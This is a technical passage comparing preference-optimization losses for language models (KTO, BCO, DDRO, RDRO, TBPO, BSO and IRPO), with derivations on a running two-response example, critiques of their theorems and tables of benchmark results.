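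*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a prospect-theory variant of logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression would use −log σ where KTO uses 1 − σ, and the logarithm makes the approval rates recoverable. But a loss that recovers the true probabilities doesn't necessarily train a better model. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made this substitution while training a fine-tuned relative of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, its GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 43.2. DPO scored 40.0 and 44.1 on the same tests.

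Binary classifier optimization (BCO) does use logistic regression. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train the policy to classify responses as good or bad, with βs − δ as the classifier's score. They prove that this loss is a strict upper bound on the DPO loss. They set the shift δ to the midpoint between the average rewards βs of good and bad responses, which tightens the bound.

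Even so, the two losses have different minima. In the example, the BCO loss is lowest when A's score is log 4 and B's is −log 4, a margin of 2.77, compared with 1.39 for DPO. BCO at a given β therefore has the same target here as DPO at β/2.

Jung and colleagues tested BCO on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as judge. The classifier did worse than DPO without the shift, but adding the shift let it beat DPO in two of four combinations of model and paired dataset. KTO and BCO both remain in use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares the two losses in detail.

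### The ratio of bad to good responses

DDRO assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the good and bad distributions:

π_ref(y) = t p_good(y) + (1 − t) p_bad(y),

where t is the share of the reference policy's responses that annotators would label good. Direct imitation learning, by contrast, treats the rejected responses alone as reference samples. Dividing by p_good and rearranging gives

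p_bad(y)/p_good(y) = [π_ref(y)/p_good(y) − t]/(1 − t).

DDRO puts the policy in place of the unknown p_good, so its estimate of the ratio is

g(y) = [π_ref(y)/π(y) − t]/(1 − t).

In the example, t = 1/2. If the policy is (0.8, 0.2), π_ref/π is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and g is 0.25 for A and 4 for B. These are the true ratios, 0.2/0.8 and 0.8/0.2.

The loss is the logistic loss for density-ratio estimation, with bad responses in the numerator and good ones in the denominator:

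E_good[log(1 + g)] + E_bad[log(1 + 1/g)].

At t = 1/2, the loss is −log(u/2) for a good response and −log(1 − u/2) for a bad one, where u = π/π_ref. The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the good responses, up to a constant. u/2 is the policy's implied estimate of how often annotators approve the response. When the policy is (0.8, 0.2), the estimates are 80% for A and 20% for B, and the average loss is at its minimum.

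### Why the gradient spikes

An approval rate can't exceed 100%, but nothing in the policy keeps u/2 below 1. As u approaches 2 on a bad response, 1 − u/2 approaches zero and the loss grows without limit. In general, this happens at u = 1/t, where g reaches zero. Beyond that point g is negative, and just past it the loss requires the logarithm of a negative number.

At t = 1/2, the loss on a bad response pushes its log probability down with strength u/(2 − u). The strength is 1 at the start of training, where u = 1, but 19 at u = 1.9 and 1,999 at u = 1.999. A bad response reaches the boundary at u = 2 when its log probability is 0.69 above the reference, or about 0.0035 per token over 200 tokens. Training on similar good responses can easily raise it that much.

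Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, partly attribute instability to the ratio p_bad/p_good, which can be infinite where one distribution produces responses that the other never does. In the loss itself, however, the gradient becomes infinite at the opposite extreme, as g falls to zero on a bad response. A very large g does little harm because the loss on a bad response is then nearly zero, and at t = 1/2 the push on a good response has strength 1 at every value of u.

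### The log-sigmoid patch

To control the spikes, DDRO replaces each response's loss L with log σ(L). This function levels off at zero as L grows, so a very large loss produces almost no additional gradient. At t = 1/2, the push on a bad response becomes u/(4 − u), which approaches 1 at the boundary instead of infinity. The loss is still undefined past the boundary, so an implementation needs another safeguard there.

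The patch also changes the optimum. Since log σ is an increasing function, applying it to the average loss would leave the minimum in place. DDRO applies it to each response before averaging, which changes how much the responses count relative to one another. If a is the policy's probability of A, the patched loss in the example is

−1.6 log(1 + a) − 0.4 log(2 − a).

This is lowest at a = 1.4, which no policy can reach, so the policy stops at (1, 0) and never produces B. If annotators approve A at rate p and B at rate 1 − p, the patched optimum is a = 3p − 1 for p between 1/3 and 2/3. When p is above 2/3, the policy always answers A.

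A method is statistically consistent if its policy converges to the intended distribution as the data grows. Takahashi and colleagues point out that DDRO's proof of consistency covers the original loss, not the patched one used in practice. DDRO adds a KL penalty with coefficient β, but Higuchi and Suzuki leave the penalty out of the gradient calculation for stability, so changing β has no effect on training.

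### The error bound for long responses

For the original loss, Higuchi and Suzuki bound the average squared difference between π(y) and p_good(y), taken over good responses. With N good and M bad responses, and a model class that contains p_good, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√M. It also includes the factor

2(1 − t)² / (t² m² μ),

where m is the smallest probability that p_good gives to any response it can produce, and μ is a lower limit on the second derivative of the generator function.

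The factor 1/m² makes the bound useless for long texts. If each token in a 200-token response has probability one half, the whole response has probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If that is the least likely good response, 1/m² is more than 10¹²⁰. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, offsetting this factor would take about 10²⁴⁰ responses.

The squared difference in probability is also a poor measure of success for long texts. If neither the policy nor the good distribution gives any response a probability above one in a million, the squared difference is at most 10⁻¹², even for an untrained policy.

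### Relative density ratios

Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), the method of Takahashi and colleagues, estimates a ratio that can't become infinite. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, define the relative density ratio of two distributions p and q as

p(x) / [α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)], with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0, the relative ratio equals the ordinary ratio. For any larger α, its denominator is at least α p(x), so it never exceeds 1/α. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.00001 at some point, the ordinary ratio is 1,000, while the relative ratio at α = 0.5 is just under 2.

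This limit matters because the error of least-squares ratio estimation depends on the largest value of the true ratio. Yamada and colleagues show that the relative ratio gives a better error bound. In their simulations with 300 samples per distribution, the estimates tended to improve as α increased. Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara, in *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, note that the relative ratio is used to detect outliers and compare datasets.

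In Yamada and colleagues' method, the user picks α freely and builds the mixture from the two samples. RDRO also builds a mixture from its good and bad responses, but assumes that this mixture equals the reference policy. If the good and bad distributions differ, this assumption can hold for at most one value of α. The share t in DDRO plays the same role, so the formulas below keep t.

### The RDRO loss

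Under the mixture assumption, the relative ratio of good responses is p_good/π_ref, and RDRO's estimate of it is u = π/π_ref. With the logistic generator, the general loss is

E_ref[log(1 + u)] + E_good[log(1 + 1/u)].

Replacing the reference average with t times the good average plus 1 − t times the bad average gives

(1 + t) log(1 + u) − log u for a good response and (1 − t) log(1 + u) for a bad one.

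Both are defined for every positive u, so RDRO needs no patch. At t = 1/2, the sum for one good and one bad response equals the pair loss of noise contrastive alignment (NCA) at β = 1. RDRO extends that loss to other values of t and to unequal numbers of good and bad responses.

The gradient for each response is the gradient of log π(y) multiplied by a coefficient. In terms of u, the coefficients are

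(tu − 1)/(1 + u) for a good response and (1 − t)u/(1 + u) for a bad one.

A negative coefficient raises a response's probability, and a positive one lowers it. RDRO therefore makes a good response more likely when u is below 1/t and less likely when u is above 1/t. The coefficient stays between −1 and t for a good response, and between 0 and 1 − t for a bad one.

The table compares the pushes at t = 1/2. A positive number means that training on a good response pushes its probability up, or that training on a bad one pushes its probability down.

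| Loss | Response | u = 0.1 | u = 1 (start) | u = 1.9 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRO, original | good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DDRO, original | bad | 0.05 | 1.00 | 19.00 | undefined |
| DDRO, patched | good | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| DDRO, patched | bad | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.90 | undefined |
| RDRO | good | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| RDRO | bad | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

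The patched DDRO loss does little to raise the probability of good responses that have become unlikely and more to raise the probability of those that are already likely, while RDRO does the reverse.

Takahashi and colleagues say that DDRO's stabilizing function arises naturally in their RDRO loss, because log(1 + u) and log σ are the same function up to signs. But RDRO applies the function to the log density ratio, as any logistic loss does, and this doesn't move the optimum. DDRO applies it to an already complete loss, which does move the optimum.

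They also explain why ordinary gradient clipping cannot replace bounded coefficients. One extreme response may determine the direction of the batch's gradient before clipping acts, whereas RDRO limits each response's coefficient beforehand. The gradient of log π(y) can still be large, so they still use clipping.

The next table shows the probability that each method's best policy assigns to A in the example. Annotators approve B whenever they would not approve A, so the two approval rates sum to 100%.

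| Approval of A | DDRO (original) and RDRO | DDRO, patched | BCO, β = 1 | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

### The tighter bound

RDRO's error bound replaces DDRO's leading factor with 2/(tμ). This removes the smallest response probability, m, and a second factor that depended on the largest value of p_bad/p_good. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that RDRO has much tighter guarantees. Both bounds depend on sample size in the same way.

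The proof has a gap that matters for long texts. One step limits how much the loss can change when the policy's probability of a response changes, but it uses a constant that applies to changes in u, which is that probability divided by π_ref(y). If π_ref(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰, a change in the probability produces a change 10⁶⁰ times as large in u. Correcting the step brings back an enormous factor of the kind that made DDRO's bound useless.

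The theorem also requires constants that exist for the logistic generator only if every ratio stays within a fixed range. The generator's second derivative, 1/(r(1 + r)), approaches zero for large ratios and infinity for small ones, and RDRO drives the ratios of bad responses toward zero.

The basic consistency result doesn't depend on this proof. If the mixture assumption holds and the model can represent p_good, then p_good minimizes the RDRO loss given unlimited data. How quickly a language model approaches p_good remains unknown.

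### What the target policy can be

DDRO and RDRO avoid a preference model by choosing a target that exists whatever the annotators' preferences are. When annotators rate responses from the reference policy, Bayes' theorem gives this target as

p_good(y) = π_ref(y) × P(annotators approve y)/t.

Since the approval probability is at most 1, no response can become more than 1/t times as likely as it was under the reference. At t = 1/2, even a response that everyone approves only doubles in probability. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling from the reference policy until annotators approve a response, which would take two attempts on average. This distribution is also the optimal policy of RLHF when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the approval probability.

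This is a modest target when the reference is already fairly good. p_good gives A and B odds of 4 to 1, while DPO at β = 0.1 would give them odds of about a million to one. KTO's target would be better for a developer who wants the most popular answer every time. But the 1/t limit keeps noisy labels from moving the policy far toward a few responses.

Takahashi and colleagues argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that it can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, each response wins a third of all comparisons, so the good distribution is uniform. Starting from a uniform reference, DPO also ends at the uniform policy, so dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't change the trained model in this example. It can change the model when preferences violate Bradley-Terry in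 other ways, though a policy still can't express a cycle.

Instead of the Bradley-Terry model, DDRO and RDRO assume that t is the same for every prompt. Suppose the example comes from a hard prompt on which annotators approve only 16% of the A's and 4% of the B's. The good distribution is still (0.8, 0.2), but t is 0.1. If half of all responses in the dataset are good and training uses t = 0.5 for every prompt, the original DDRO loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.56, and the RDRO loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.94. Both methods are consistent when their assumption holds, but here neither gives the correct probability of 0.8.

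Both methods also assume that good and bad responses come from the same mix of prompts. This assumption fails whenever t varies and people rate responses one at a time, because easy prompts then supply more of the good responses. Jung and colleagues describe a model that writes well and codes badly, so most good responses come from writing prompts and most bad ones from coding prompts. Unlike DDRO and RDRO, BCO corrects for this by training a small classifier on the prompts and using it to reweight the bad responses.

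Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that t probably varies across prompts in their own datasets, but they argue that RDRO still performs well, that changing t has little effect on its scores, and that the error bound stays finite for any fixed t between 0 and 1. The first two points are reasonable practical evidence. In the running example, setting t to 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5 also changes A's best probability only to 0.86 or 0.68. The error bound is weak support because the theorem assumes that the mixture is correct at the chosen t. Takahashi and colleagues suggest using a small model to predict a separate t for each prompt.

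They also list the need for fully labeled data as a limitation and propose adapting methods that learn from positive and unlabeled examples. They use "true human preference" to mean the distribution behind one dataset's good labels, and explicitly say that it is not a preference all humans share.

### Experiments

Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with KTO and DDRO. They trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3 Instruct with 3 and 8 billion, using two datasets:

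- UF-G has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses from UltraFeedback, with one response per prompt.
- MIX-14K splits 6,750 preference pairs into 6,750 good and 6,750 bad responses.

They trained each model for one epoch, roughly 105 to 125 steps, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They set t to the share of good responses in the dataset, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge.

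| Dataset and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Original pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Original pairs, SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

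RDRO scores up to 1.7 points higher than DDRO on UF-G, and the two score about the same on MIX-14K. The leads on UF-G are statistically significant for both Llama models, but the test accounts only for variation between training runs. The models from all runs answer the same instructions, so the test leaves out the error from the choice of instructions, which is about a point for scores in this range. RDRO also beat DDRO on UF-G at every value of t that Takahashi and colleagues tried.

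DPO and SimPO, which train on the original pairs, score higher than RDRO on both Qwen models and lower on both Llama models. Takahashi and colleagues emphasize the Llama results and note that paired labels contain more information. They didn't test BCO. They also don't report the models' scores before training, so the results don't show how much any method improved the models.

Neither dataset fits the mixture assumption. The same responses are used to train four different reference policies, and one mixture can't equal all four. UF-G appears to contain responses written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Takahashi and colleagues say that this model labeled the data, but Jung and colleagues describe a similar set in which it wrote the responses, with a helpfulness score of 5 counting as good. The 0.39 share of good responses would then be GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate, not Llama's. In MIX-14K, the share is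 0.5 only because every pair has one good and one bad response. These experiments test RDRO as a practical loss and provide no direct evidence for its consistency guarantee.

In the training curves for Llama 8B on UF-G, gradients are smaller under DDRO than under RDRO. Takahashi and colleagues reply that stability should mean avoiding exploding gradients and large departures from the reference policy. RDRO did better by that standard, because patched DDRO moved the log ratios of both good and bad responses much further. This is consistent with the calculation in which the patched loss overshoots to (1, 0).

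KTO could probably do better on UF-G than its reported results. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO on 8-billion-parameter models, but Takahashi and colleagues used one tenth of that for every method.

The class weights may matter more. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing λ_D and λ_U so that the total weight on good responses is 1 to 1.5 times that on bad ones. Takahashi and colleagues don't describe changing the default weights, and the defaults would give a ratio of 0.63 on UF-G. DDRO and RDRO average the two collections separately, so they don't have this imbalance.

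On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 8B scored 19.0% after KTO training on UF-G, compared with 61.5% for DDRO and 70.1% for RDRO. On the balanced MIX-14K, KTO scored 66.8%, close to DDRO's 69.9% and RDRO's 69.4%. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' own tests on balanced data, the BIG-Bench Hard score was 52.6 with a weight ratio of 1, 50.6 with 0.75, and 30.5 with 0.5. Rerunning KTO on UF-G with λ_D between 1.6 and 2.4 would show how much of RDRO's lead comes from the weights.

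## Ratio matching for tokens, for safety labels and without a reference model

Bregman preference optimization (BPO) estimates one ratio for each pair of responses, using a single label and a frozen reference policy. Three methods published in 2026 each change one part of this method. TBPO compares the two responses token by token, BSO adds labels for unsafe responses, and IRPO uses a classifier instead of the reference policy.

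### Preferences over the next token

A language model generates one token at a time, but a preference label covers a whole response. *TokenRatio* (ICML 2026) therefore applies the Bradley-Terry model to individual tokens. Its method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), needs a score for every possible next token. TBPO-Q uses Q(s, z), the expected reward if the model adds token z to the text s and the reference policy generates the rest. TBPO-A uses the advantage, which is Q(s, z) minus the average of Q over next tokens sampled from the reference policy.

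After each text s, the optimal policy maximizes the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy's next-token distribution. The solution has the usual form:

π_opt(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(Q(s, z)/β) / Z(s).

TBPO's optimal policy differs from DPO's because Q is the expected reward when the reference policy finishes the response. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between two openings. After the first, it gets a reward of log 4 or 0 with equal probability, and after the second, it always gets log 2. The average rewards are the same, so TBPO's optimal policy also uses both openings equally often. DPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1 favors the first opening by 512 to 1, because it can then favor the continuation with reward log 4.

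### One label for every position

In DPO, Z cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. TBPO compares token t of the chosen response with token t of the rejected one, and once the responses diverge, these tokens follow different texts. Position 40 might hold "Paris" in one response and "because" in the other. The two values of Z then remain, and the model ratio at position t is

R_t = {[π(l_t)/π_ref(l_t)] / [π(w_t)/π_ref(w_t)] × Z(text before l_t)/Z(text before w_t)}^β,

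where w_t and l_t are the chosen and rejected tokens, and each probability depends on the text before its token. If the chosen response has already had the better opening, the last factor is below 1, and the loss credits less of the win to the next token.

Computing Z exactly would require the expected reward of every continuation. TBPO-Q instead predicts log Z with a small network attached to the language model's last layer, and blocks this network's gradients from reaching the language model. The paper doesn't specify the network's loss. If it is the preference loss, the network can reduce it without any change to the policy, by giving high values to the openings of chosen responses and low values to those of rejected ones.

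TBPO-A has no Z. Its correction is the exponential of the KL divergence from the reference policy to the optimal one after the rejected text, minus the same divergence after the chosen text. TBPO-A substitutes the current policy for the optimal one and estimates each divergence as u − 1 − log u, where u is the policy's density ratio for a token sampled from the reference policy. This token must be freshly sampled, because reusing the dataset's tokens would make the logarithms cancel and leave a margin of β(u_w − u_l), which is a different loss.

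Individual tokens have no preference labels, so TBPO applies the pair's label at every position. Its loss is the BPO loss, h'(R_t)R_t − h(R_t) − h'(1/R_t), averaged over positions up to the end of the shorter response. Any later tokens in the longer response have no effect on training. The experiments use scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA) with λ = 0 and s = 4, so each position contributes (R_t + log R_t)/4.

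### What the theorems cover

*TokenRatio* proves that a sufficiently flexible policy is optimal if it minimizes the Bregman divergence between the true token odds and R_t. The proof assumes that the data cover every combination of token and preceding text, and it uses the exact correction for Z. A second theorem states that the trainable loss equals this divergence plus a constant, but this equality doesn't hold when only whole responses are labeled.

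The paper treats the probability that A beats B as the product of the probabilities that each of A's tokens beats B's token at the same position. Suppose A and B have two tokens each, and A's token is favored by 2 to 1 at both positions. A then wins both positions with probability 4/9, B wins both with probability 1/9, and they split with probability 4/9. A dataset of whole-response labels has no label for a split, so A wins 80% of the labeled comparisons, as in the running example. In the labeled data, A's token therefore wins 80% of the time at each position, and the loss is minimized at token odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The error grows with length, and with ten such positions the minimum would be at odds of 1,024 to 1 for each token.

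Apart from the correction for the preceding text, TBPO's formula copies the response label to every token, although *TokenRatio* calls the method a principled surrogate and says it does more than this. TBPO is probably better understood as a new training loss than as a way to recover token preferences from response labels.

TBPO's loss behaves quite differently from DPO's. Suppose each position in a 200-token pair has a margin of 0.1, ignoring the correction. The total margin is then 20, which reduces DPO's gradient weight on the pair to about two billionths of β. TBPO's gradient weight on each token is still 95% of its starting value, because the loss is applied to each token's margin separately.

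All BPO losses are nearly the same when margins are this small, so if TBPO trains better models, the Bregman family is unlikely to be the cause.

### TBPO's results, with BPO as a baseline

The experiments started from fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. TDPO and TIS-DPO are earlier token-level methods. TDPO adds a KL constraint at each token, and TIS-DPO weights tokens by their estimated contribution to the reward.

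| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO without the correction | – | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

BPO scores below DPO on both models. If the two methods' errors are independent, the gaps are about 1.6 and 0.8 standard errors, which is too small to show that BPO is worse. But the results suggest that BPO's advantage over DPO in dialogue and chat doesn't extend to these tests. The TBPO team had to write its own version of BPO and used the published settings, although Kim and colleagues used different values of λ for different tasks.

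TBPO beats DPO by about 4 points on Llama, far more than the choice of test questions could explain. Setting the correction to 1 halves that lead. The two ways of estimating the correction score almost the same. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

TBPO-Q makes a surprising gain on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. On Llama, it scores 3.7 points higher than supervised fine-tuning, while the other methods all score within 0.7 points of it. Preference pairs are unlikely to have taught the model that many facts. Five of the six tests, including MMLU, compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers, and a token-level loss could change these probabilities without adding knowledge. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, TBPO-A scores 79.22 and DPO 74.20. That improvement is harder to explain this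 way.

*TokenRatio* attributes the better reasoning to early decisions. In one of the paper's examples, three-quarters of the students in a grade have a desktop computer and 20 students don't. The model trained with TBPO sets a quarter of the total equal to 20 and gets 80. The baseline starts by subtracting 20 from 75, and all its later steps build on that mistake. The example illustrates the idea, but testing it would require training only on early or only on late tokens.

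The dialogue evaluation used two judge models to compare each method's responses to 200 Anthropic-HH prompts with the responses that annotators had preferred. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A won 96.0% of comparisons, TDPO 90.5% and DPO 87.5%. TBPO's responses were also shorter than the other methods'. On MT-Bench, TBPO-Q won about three-quarters of its comparisons with DPO and two-thirds of those with TDPO, counting ties as half a win. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, TBPO's responses were more varied than DPO's.

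Swapping the labels of 10% of the training pairs lowered TBPO-Q's average on Llama from 70.38 to 67.47. That is still above DPO's average with clean labels, but the other methods were not retrained on the noisy data, so it isn't clear which method tolerates noise best. TBPO took 41% to 54% longer to train than DPO.

### A safety penalty in the model ratio

Helpfulness labels can reward harmful answers, because the most useful reply to a dangerous request is often the most dangerous one. *BSO*, a May 2026 paper from the same group as TBPO, adds a second kind of label to each pair. Let s(y) be 1 if a response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Bregman safety optimization (BSO) subtracts a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response and otherwise keeps the usual objective. The optimal policy's odds become

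π_safe(w)/π_safe(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × [P(w beats l)/P(l beats w)]^(1/β) × exp(−C[s(w) − s(l)]/β),

where the preference probabilities refer to helpfulness only.

The ratio to be estimated is the same one as in BPO, between pairs with reversed helpfulness labels and pairs with the original ones. Safety enters only through the model ratio,

R = exp(−m − C[s(w) − s(l)]).

Reversing a pair changes the sign of both the margin and the safety term, so R still becomes 1/R and the BPO derivation holds for every generator function. SimPO's fixed target margin keeps its sign when a pair is reversed, so R does not become 1/R in that case.

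Suppose A in the running example is unsafe and B is safe, with β = 1. The optimal policy produces A 80% of the time without a penalty and 17% of the time with a penalty of C = 3. As C grows, the policy stops producing unsafe responses wherever a safe one is available. It then matches the solution of the constrained problem that earlier safety methods were designed to solve.

With the logistic generator, the loss is −log σ(m + C[s(w) − s(l)]). This is the loss of SafeDPO, a 2026 method that introduced its safety margin as a heuristic. The abstract of *BSO* mentions recovering existing methods, but the paper derives only one, SafeDPO. It doesn't derive Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and cost models, or SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and then safety.

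### Why BSO swaps the pairs

The penalty changes how strongly each comparison affects the policy, but not in which direction. In the example with C = 3, each comparison that A wins makes A more likely at the start of training, but with a logistic weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, while each one that B wins has a weight of 0.95. B wins only a fifth of the comparisons, but their total weight is about five times that of the comparisons A wins, so the policy moves toward B, the safe response. If the dataset has only one label for the pair and A won, no comparison moves the policy toward B.

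BSO therefore edits the data before training, much as SafeDPO does. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps the labels. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. The paper presents this as a way to get the effect of a very large C without numerical problems. For data with one label per pair, the swap matters more than this suggests, because it is what reverses the gradient. The drawback of dropping pairs is that a dangerous prompt with only unsafe responses disappears from training.

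The proof of optimality applies to the original labels. After the swap, the safe response wins every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so the best margin on those pairs is infinite. The loss still includes the penalty, which now acts as a target for the margin.

In the main experiments C is 30, which *BSO* describes as moderate. A mixed pair then starts with R = e³⁰, or about 10¹³. This does little harm under the logistic loss, because a pair's weight never exceeds 1. Under SBA the weight has no upper limit, and at the paper's λ of 0.2 a mixed pair starts with about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the weight of an ordinary pair. The listed settings cap the size of each batch's gradient but include no limit on R. If R is unlimited, the ordinary pairs influence training only in batches that contain no mixed pair. With batches of 16, about 3% of batches would contain no mixed pair if a fifth of the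 pairs were mixed.

### Helpfulness and safety in the BSO experiments

The tests used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training pairs with both kinds of label. One scoring model rated the helpfulness of the trained models' responses, and another classified them as harmless or harmful. The comparison covers supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, but not DPO or BPO, so it can't show how much the safety labels add to ordinary preference training.

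The results appear as charts without a table of scores. On both models, supervised fine-tuning is relatively helpful but produces the most harmful responses, and the three earlier safety methods reduce harm but lose some helpfulness. BSO scores best on both helpfulness and harmlessness, by a wider margin on Qwen than on Llama. DeepSeek-V4, judging the Llama responses, also ranked BSO first on both measures.

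A sweep over C on Qwen shows the trade-off more directly. With a small penalty, responses stay helpful but become only slightly safer. C = 30 gives the best balance, and at that value BSO is slightly more harmless than SafeDPO. At C = 40 and above, helpfulness falls without further gain in safety. In the sweep over λ, results peak at 0.2, decline gently up to 0.5, and collapse at 0.6 and 1.0.

BSO's best settings come from 13 combinations of C and λ, and the paper mentions no separate data for choosing them. SafeDPO differs from BSO mainly in the generator function, so a fair test would tune SafeDPO's margin just as thoroughly. Rerunning BSO with an upper limit on R would also help. The paper attributes the peak at λ = 0.2 to mild amplification of the safety pairs, but at C = 30 those pairs start at 5 × 10¹² times the ordinary weight even when λ = 0.

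### A classifier in place of the reference policy

DPO's optimal policy inherits the reference policy's odds, including its mistakes. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace the reference with two distributions that nobody has to write down, the chosen and the rejected. Implicit policy regularized preference optimization (IRPO) starts from

maximize E_π[r(y) − β log p_rejected(y)] − β KL(π ‖ p_chosen).

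The KL term favors text like the chosen responses, and the added reward discourages text like the rejected ones. The optimal policy is

π_opt(y) ∝ [p_chosen(y)/p_rejected(y)] exp(r(y)/β).

This is DPO's solution with the ratio p_chosen/p_rejected in place of π_ref. The ratio does not need to sum to 1, because only the odds between responses matter.

IRPO estimates the ratio by logistic regression, with a classifier that learns to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Writing g(y) for the logarithm of the estimate, the loss for a pair is

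−log σ(β[log π(w) − log π(l)] − β[g(w) − g(l)]).

The second bracket replaces SimPO's target margin γ with a value that the classifier sets for each pair. Unlike γ, this value changes sign when the pair is reversed, so any Bregman loss could replace the logistic one without moving the optimum, though Jang and colleagues use only the logistic loss. A second version of IRPO divides each log probability and each g by the length of the response, as SimPO does with its log probabilities.

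In the running example, the classifier's ratio is 4 for A and 0.25 for B, so IRPO's optimal odds of A to B are 16 × 4^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 64 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for DPO. IRPO in effect counts the annotators' preference three times, once in the reward and once in each of the two distributions. At β = 0.1 the extra factor of 16 makes little practical difference, since DPO's odds are already about a million to one.

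### What keeps IRPO's policy from drifting

The objective appears to tie the policy to the chosen responses, but the reward for avoiding rejected responses cancels most of that tie. Combining the two terms gives

E_π[r(y) + β log(p_chosen(y)/p_rejected(y))] + β × entropy of π.

Chosen and rejected responses are both fluent text, and what they have in common cancels in their density ratio, so nothing in the objective except the reward favors fluent text over nonsense.

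If we add a meaningless string C to the example, with the same reward as B, and the classifier can't tell which distribution it came from and gives it a ratio of 1, then at β = 1 IRPO's optimal policy makes C four times as likely as B. DPO's optimal policy would almost never produce C, because the reference policy almost never does. There are so many meaningless strings of any given length that together they could get nearly all the probability under IRPO's optimal policy.

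IRPO limits how far the policy moves during training by starting from a fine-tuned model that already writes fluently, using small learning rates, and changing probabilities only through the responses in the dataset. SimPO does the same. This works to a degree, but the policy still drifts somewhat, and its answers get longer. Mistral-Base wrote 924 characters per AlpacaEval 2 answer before preference training, 1,712 after DPO and 3,297 after IRPO. The length-normalized version of IRPO brought this down to 1,635.

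To support their objective, Jang and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty toward the chosen distribution leads to at least as much expected reward as one toward the reference, provided the chosen distribution favors better responses more than the reference does. This condition is plausible, but a smaller β would raise the expected reward too. The proof for the added reward term needs a much stronger assumption, that the reference policy never gives a better response more probability than a worse one, which would make a string of random characters at least as likely as a good answer.

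### IRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

Jang and colleagues tested IRPO in four settings, two with Mistral-7B and two with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tuned every baseline but did not include BPO among the baselines. The table shows one setting for each model. The ArmoRM reward model labeled the Llama responses, as in the BPO experiment.

| Model and measure | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, length-normalized |
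|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 22.7 | 33.8 | 38.1 | 29.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 25.4 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct, answer length (characters) | 1,721 | 2,074 | 3,476 | 2,332 |
| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard, raw (%) | 19.1 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard, style-controlled (%) | 23.1 | 24.8 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
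| Llama, AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 44.0 |
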